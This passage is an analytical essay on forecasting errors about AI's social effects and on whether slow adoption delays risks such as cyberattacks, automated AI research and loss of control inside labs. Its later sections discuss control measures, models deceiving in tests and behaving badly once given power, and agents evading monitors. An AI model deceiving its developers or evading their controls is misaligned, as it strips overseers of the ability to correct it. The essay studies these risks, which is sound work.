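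Buehler and colleagues also found that people tend to blame late work on outside events that are unlikely to recur, so they don't learn from it. Altman blamed economic inertia, which is outside his company but neither temporary nor unusual. If he believes that explanation, his next forecast should allow for a longer lag.

### Who joins, and who publishes

People who expect AI to change the world soon have more reason to work on it than people who don't. AI Impacts, a research group, argued that this makes experts' dates for human-level AI too early. In an older collection of predictions, people working on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. These two groups made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, so an average of public predictions mostly reflected the opinions of people who had chosen to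 work in the field.

AI Impacts acknowledged that the AGI researchers might simply have known more. That now seems more plausible, since recent progress has shown that many forecasts by other experts were far too cautious.

Public forecasts can be biased even when the people in a field are not. Someone who thinks a change is impossible has no date to publish, and someone who thinks it is 50 years away may see little point in publishing that forecast. If only the half of a group with the earliest dates publishes, three-quarters of the group will think the median published date is too early. Surveys reduce this problem by inviting people who would not have volunteered a forecast, though sceptics can still decline to answer.

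Selection for optimism should make forecasts of both capabilities and impact too early, so it can't explain why anyone would forecast one well and the other badly. It also fits the 2025 survey badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as probably more bullish about rapid near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world, yet they expected only about half the actual revenue.

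### Money, recruits and influence

An AI company's leader who says AI will soon transform the economy makes the company more attractive to investors and ambitious engineers. Such claims can also persuade governments to take the company's advice seriously. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large construction projects sometimes underestimate costs and delays on purpose to win approval. Bold forecasters may also get more publicity even when nobody is being dishonest. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* reports Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

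Other incentives encourage cautious forecasts. A company that misses an ambitious sales forecast may lose investors' trust, so it has a reason to publish a modest one that it can easily beat. Warnings about unemployment make AI sound powerful, but they also give legislators a reason to tax or restrict it. In August 2026 Altman complained that the industry talked too much about extinction and job losses and had failed to explain AI's benefits, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*.

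Incentives could therefore lead the same person to forecast boldly for the next decade and cautiously for the next quarter. Amodei's statements fit this pattern, since he expects trillions of dollars in AI revenue by the end of 2029 but underestimated Anthropic's growth in 2026. OpenAI's recent sales forecast does not fit, because it was too high. Almost any forecast would serve a leader's interests with some audience, so it is easy to find a motive for one after the fact.

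A better test is whether leaders change their forecasts when their incentives change. Wallstreetcn reports that several leaders softened their warnings about jobs in mid-2026, and suggests that they wanted a more appealing story for stock market listings and were worried about public hostility. But it also mentions that the predicted job losses had not appeared in the data, which would be a good reason to soften a warning. Amodei said he had issued his warning to help policymakers prepare. In June, five months before Anthropic went public, he was still warning that job losses might be lasting, which is some evidence that the listing did not determine his views.

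### Errors that come from distance

Outsiders have made many of the same early predictions about jobs. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace nearly half of American white-collar workers, but Wallstreetcn reports that Ford has since hired hundreds more engineers, partly to check the quality of automated tools. Karger and colleagues quote Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, as saying that AI "will eliminate jobs". Bramwell (2026) reports that economists joined technology leaders in July 2026 in warning of large-scale job displacement. These outsiders may have got the idea from AI companies, but they came to believe it without working at one.

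Distance from the labs also leads people to underestimate what AI can do. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Many of these experts worked on narrow problems such as computer vision, far from the largest language models. In 2016, they predicted dates for 32 milestones. By early 2023, six had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late, so the forecasts showed no consistent bias.

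The researchers who answered the same questions in the summer of 2022 did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none arrived later. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They also predicted that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although an AI had reached that level in 2019. Alexander suspects that many people pick a reasonable-sounding number of years and give about the same number whenever they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years.

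The mathematics forecasts have since turned out to be further off. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066, and in 2022 the median forecast was 2037. AI did it in 2026, 40 and 11 years earlier than those forecasts. Epoch AI also mentions a study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help people with biological work.

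A mistake about when a capability will arrive carries over into forecasts of its social effects. Someone who expects a piece of hospital software 11 years too late will also expect its effect on hospitals 11 years too late, even if they understand hospitals perfectly.

### Which explanations fit which insiders

The best-supported explanations for leaders' distorted forecasts are that they are overconfident about their own products and generalise from their own companies. Musk's missed dates are good evidence of overconfidence, and Altman's admission is weaker evidence of generalising. Incentives probably matter too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of sincere belief.

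Selection and an unusual workplace should both strongly affect AI company employees, who chose to join the industry and spend all day with colleagues who use AI heavily. Yet in Karger and colleagues' survey, employees' forecasts resembled economists'. The effects may be weak, or the survey may have been too small to detect them. Employees might also speak more boldly among colleagues than in a survey. Nobody has yet shown that working at an AI company makes a person's impact forecasts worse.

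Close observers have no products to sell, and their scored forecasts missed in both directions, some too high and some too low. Missing information explains these errors better than optimism does, though it can't fully explain the revenue forecasts.

A fairly cheap survey could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask AI company employees to forecast next year's AI use in software firms, banks, hospitals and courts, with half answering anonymously and half signing their answers. If employees generalise from their own workplace, their forecasts should be about right for software firms and too high for other organisations, especially those least like their own. If they only lack information, their errors should also be larger for less familiar organisations, but some forecasts should be too high and others too low. If incentives are the main problem, the anonymous forecasts should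 be noticeably more cautious than the signed ones.

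## Do slow social effects mean more time before serious risks?

Insiders may expect social change too early, but that is a reason to dismiss only their warnings about dangers that depend on many people using AI. A criminal can use an AI agent to attack a hospital's computers even if the hospital has never used one. An AI company can use its own models to do its research while most offices still use them to draft emails.

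The table sorts six risks by how much adoption they need. The lags are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Risk | Who has to use AI | Likely diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Employers across the economy | Years to decades |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Most companies and governments | Years to decades |
| Cyberattacks | A few attackers | Months |
| Biological attacks | A few people, who also need materials and laboratory skills | Months to years |
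| Automated AI research | One AI company | Close to zero |
| Loss of control inside an AI company | The same company | Close to zero |

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and consent. If AI replaces people in those roles, that dependence weakens and people gradually lose influence, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care about wage earners. Loss of control inside a company is a more sudden danger, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can't stop it.

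Military AI falls between these cases, since a few officials can adopt it for a whole country. The AI Futures Project points out that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in its scenario. The contracts don't show how much soldiers use AI, but the project underestimated how quickly the department would move.

### One capability date, three risk dates

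Suppose that in 2029 an AI system can do any computer-based job, including AI research and hacking, as cheaply and reliably as a skilled employee. Its developer immediately uses it for AI research. Criminals get an equally capable system a year later, and employers take ten years to replace enough people to cause mass unemployment.

| Risk | Capability date | Lag | Risk date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | 2029 | 0 years | 2029 |
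| Cyberattacks using such a system | 2029 | 1 year | 2030 |
| Mass unemployment | 2029 | 10 years | 2039 |

An insider who allowed only two years for adoption would have predicted mass unemployment in 2031. Correcting that mistake moves the unemployment date eight years later but doesn't change the other two dates. If the insider instead predicted the capability three years too early, all three dates move three years later.

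So even if slow adoption by firms is a reason to discount an insider's forecast about jobs, it isn't a reason to discount the same person's forecast about automated research. If the job forecast failed because the technology fell short, as Tesla's did in 2020, that is a reason to doubt the research forecast too. Forecasting benchmarks accurately doesn't guarantee good judgement about danger, since forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their beliefs about catastrophe.

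The example leaves out two ways serious risks could arrive sooner. Many cyberattacks require much less than a system that can do every job, so misuse can start earlier. Automated research could also speed up later progress. If it doubled the pace from 2029, a system that would otherwise have arrived in 2033 would arrive in 2031.

### Jobs and human influence

Slow adoption does give governments more time to prepare for mass unemployment. They could use it to improve unemployment insurance or change how they tax work. Research so far suggests fewer openings for young people in some exposed jobs, but no widespread loss of work. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay arguing against Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that labour markets may change slowly until 2035, but says that how fast they change is the wrong question to ask about AI's dangers.

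The time is harder to use well against a gradual loss of influence, because there may be no obvious moment to act. When an agency lets AI decide benefit claims, it saves money and the change looks small, as does the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor take related risks seriously, including inequality, concentration of power and the erosion of trust. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than catastrophic ones, because the former come from people using AI to pursue their own interests.

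But some of the risks on their list don't need broad adoption. A government can use AI for mass surveillance even when most employers in the country have barely begun to use it.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Criminals have adopted AI faster than most companies have. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the model could complete all 32 steps, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. A real network with people watching it may be harder to break into.

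Real attacks increased within months. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. If the capability arrived in April and the effect in September, the lag was about five months. This estimate is rough because many of the attackers used cheaper models than GPT-5.5 and most of their attacks were probably simpler than the test.

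Figures from Japan suggest how large the rise may be. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times higher in October. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but nobody knows how many, and one campaign against a widely used product could account for many of the reports.

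The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but found nothing else new about them. Although they are far from a catastrophe, they show that one kind of harm can grow quickly while AI assists with only about 6% of American working hours.

Evidence on biological weapons is thinner and comes mainly from tests. For example, OpenAI's "high" rating for biological and chemical risk is a judgement about how a model might help an attacker, not evidence that anyone has tried to use one that way. *AI is not normal technology* nevertheless calls biosecurity the most concrete of the catastrophic risks.

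Narayanan and Kapoor respond that information about biological weapons is already available online. They argue that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment works against attackers whether or not they use AI. They are right that an attacker still has to do physical work, which probably makes the lag longer than for cyberattacks. Their comparison with the internet is less convincing, because a web page can't answer questions about why an experiment failed. A long period without an attack would also offer little reassurance, since very few people want to carry one out and a single person might be able to.

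### Automated AI research

Slow adoption is hardly an obstacle inside the labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, which is more than most companies pay any employee. The three leading companies have produced different kinds of evidence about how much of the research their agents can do.

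| Company | Finding | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March | Researchers chose which tasks to hand over |
| Google | In October, no significant speed-up of AI research as a whole | Parts of the research are already automated |
| Anthropic | By November, progress was about twice as fast as in October 2025, mostly because of AI | Anthropic withheld many of the figures |

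OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, far more often than on complex coding. Longer tasks also required more help, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still considered the acceleration dangerous enough to call for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A company leader has little commercial reason to ask for either, though his request doesn't show that his forecast is right.

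Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of the company's research but that people remained involved. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google attributed its new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

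About six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, seemed to take a different view. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps researchers design models, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu said Google would keep human oversight, and he did not claim that the process runs without people.

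The two statements may be compatible, because AI can help with many parts of the research without making the whole much faster. The incentives also differed, since reporting rapid acceleration in a safety report would invite demands for stricter safeguards, while describing it in an interview makes a company look like a leader. Google's October report deserves more weight because it included measurements. The four versions of Gemini 4 that Google released in five weeks are weaker evidence, since a company can make several versions of one model without discovering anything new.

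The finding about Anthropic comes from METR's assessment of 5 November. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a blog post by invertedpassion (2026), describes the assessment and warns that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and would benefit from appearing to accelerate. If the finding is correct, research that once took two years now takes one. That would greatly affect when later capabilities arrive, although AI is still far from doing research without people.

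Sceptics can also point out that the labs are far behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of research task that agents inside the companies complete 80% of the time with the length the scenario implied. The scenario's figure is 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark results are also too high, by factors of 33 and 41 respectively.

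Closing a 111-fold gap takes fewer than seven doublings, which means a delay of about three and a half years if task length doubles every six months. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, so the delay could be longer. This is an error about capability, so it postpones every date in the worked example, including the one for automated research.

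### Does slow deployment keep the harm small?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deploying it. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that organisations would find such faults long before they trusted the system with anything important.

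They also describe ways to keep control without having a person approve every decision. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor what it does, limit its access to what each task requires and install automatic cut-offs. They note that caution has helped companies succeed in driverless cars, where Waymo leads the market and Cruise fell behind after losing its permit. Narayanan writes in his slides, about catastrophic risks generally, that "we have work to do but we're on track".

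The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, but doubts they would work against a much more capable system. It compares the problem to computer security, where strong passwords and caution with suspicious emails will stop an ordinary criminal, but a foreign intelligence service has the money and skill to find another way in. The AI Futures Project would therefore concentrate on making sure AI systems don't want to cause harm.

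The paperclip example fits a bank better than an AI lab. A bank can test a system on minor tasks for years before giving it control of payments. A lab that wants to automate research has to give agents access to valuable code and computers early, because the research requires them. It can do this before anyone outside has used the model. Giving agents this access is a form of deployment, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also supports strict controls inside labs, but it gives no reason to expect a delay there.

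The example also assumes that a faulty system will reveal its faults. A model might behave well in tests and badly once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem. They argue that AI can help detect it and that developers can inspect a model's internal workings. The most important disagreement between the two sides is probably over how well those methods will work on more capable models, which economic data can't settle.

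The AI Futures Project's case also depends on several uncertain steps. AI would have to speed up research far more than it has so far, and the systems that result would have to escape their developers' control. They would then need a way to do damage from inside a company that relies on others for electricity, chips and money. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control "speculative" because further research might show that the risk is zero.

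The AI Futures Project replies that some people made a similar mistake in early 2020, when they treated a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. One well-chosen example can't show how often speculative warnings come true. But the reply is right that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe.

### Defences take time to spread

Protection against AI misuse is also a technology that people have to adopt. A hospital becomes safer from AI-assisted hackers only after it has bought new software, installed it and trained its staff, all of which hospitals tend to do slowly. The period of exposure is:

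**years of exposure = defence lag − attack lag**

The slow adoption that protects workers from sudden job losses can also leave their employers open to attack for longer. If attackers start using a new capability after one year, hospitals that take two years to protect themselves are exposed for one year, and hospitals that take ten years are exposed for nine.

This already seems to be happening. The British agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the defences existed but many organisations had not put them in place.

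Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. Google, for example, has added language models to tools that test widely used software for faults. Finding flaws this way helps organisations that install updates promptly, but it can leave others worse off, because an update can show attackers where the flaw was.

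Letting defenders use a powerful model before everyone else can give them more time. But in April, when Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Transformer described as only slightly worse at cyberattacks. So when one company holds back a model, defenders have a head start only until a competitor releases a similar one.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose broader attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies. They argue this would make many products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer what they call resilience, which includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say resilience also matters for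 less dramatic harms.

Most of these measures are sensible whichever side is right, but they also take time, because legislatures have to pass the rules and thousands of organisations have to follow them. The EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. If institutions adapt as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they may also be slow to become resilient.

Oversight of the labs could spread much faster, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If a law required them to report how much of their research is done by AI, very few organisations would have to change, so the main delay would be in passing the law.

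### Better warning signs than GDP

GDP is a poor warning sign for risks that can arise without much adoption of AI. Suppose an AI company pays 5,000 researchers $1 million each. Their combined pay is $5 billion, less than 0.02% of the American economy, so AI could take over all their work without visibly changing GDP. GDP can also rise for unrelated reasons, as it has during the boom in data centre construction.

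A major capability can arrive with little outward sign. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives the example of the popular version of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can converse like a person. People had discussed this milestone for decades, but when computers passed it, daily life went on much as before.

For someone who expects AI to spread slowly, the lack of a visible effect on GDP is only weak evidence that AI isn't dangerous. Suppose this person sees a 50% chance that a dangerous capability arrived in 2029. If it did, they expect only a 10% chance that it will visibly affect GDP by 2031. When 2031 passes without any effect, they should lower their estimate that the capability exists only from 50% to 47%. Someone with the same 50% starting estimate who expected fast adoption, and had put the chance of a visible effect at 80%, should lower theirs to 17%.

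Other indicators suit each risk better.

| Risk | What to watch |
|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Hiring, hours and pay by age and occupation |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Workers' share of national income; how many official decisions nobody reviews |
| Cyberattacks | Reported breaches; how long organisations take to fix known flaws |
| Biological attacks | Trials of how much AI helps beginners; how many suppliers screen their orders |
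| Automated AI research | Share of research done without help; progress compared with the earlier trend |
| Loss of control inside a company | Cases of agents evading controls; how often monitors catch them in tests |

Governments publish indicators for unemployment, so anyone can follow them, but the indicators for research and loss of control come from a few companies that decide what to reveal. METR could assess Anthropic's progress only with the company's cooperation, and it had to leave many of the important figures out of its published assessment.
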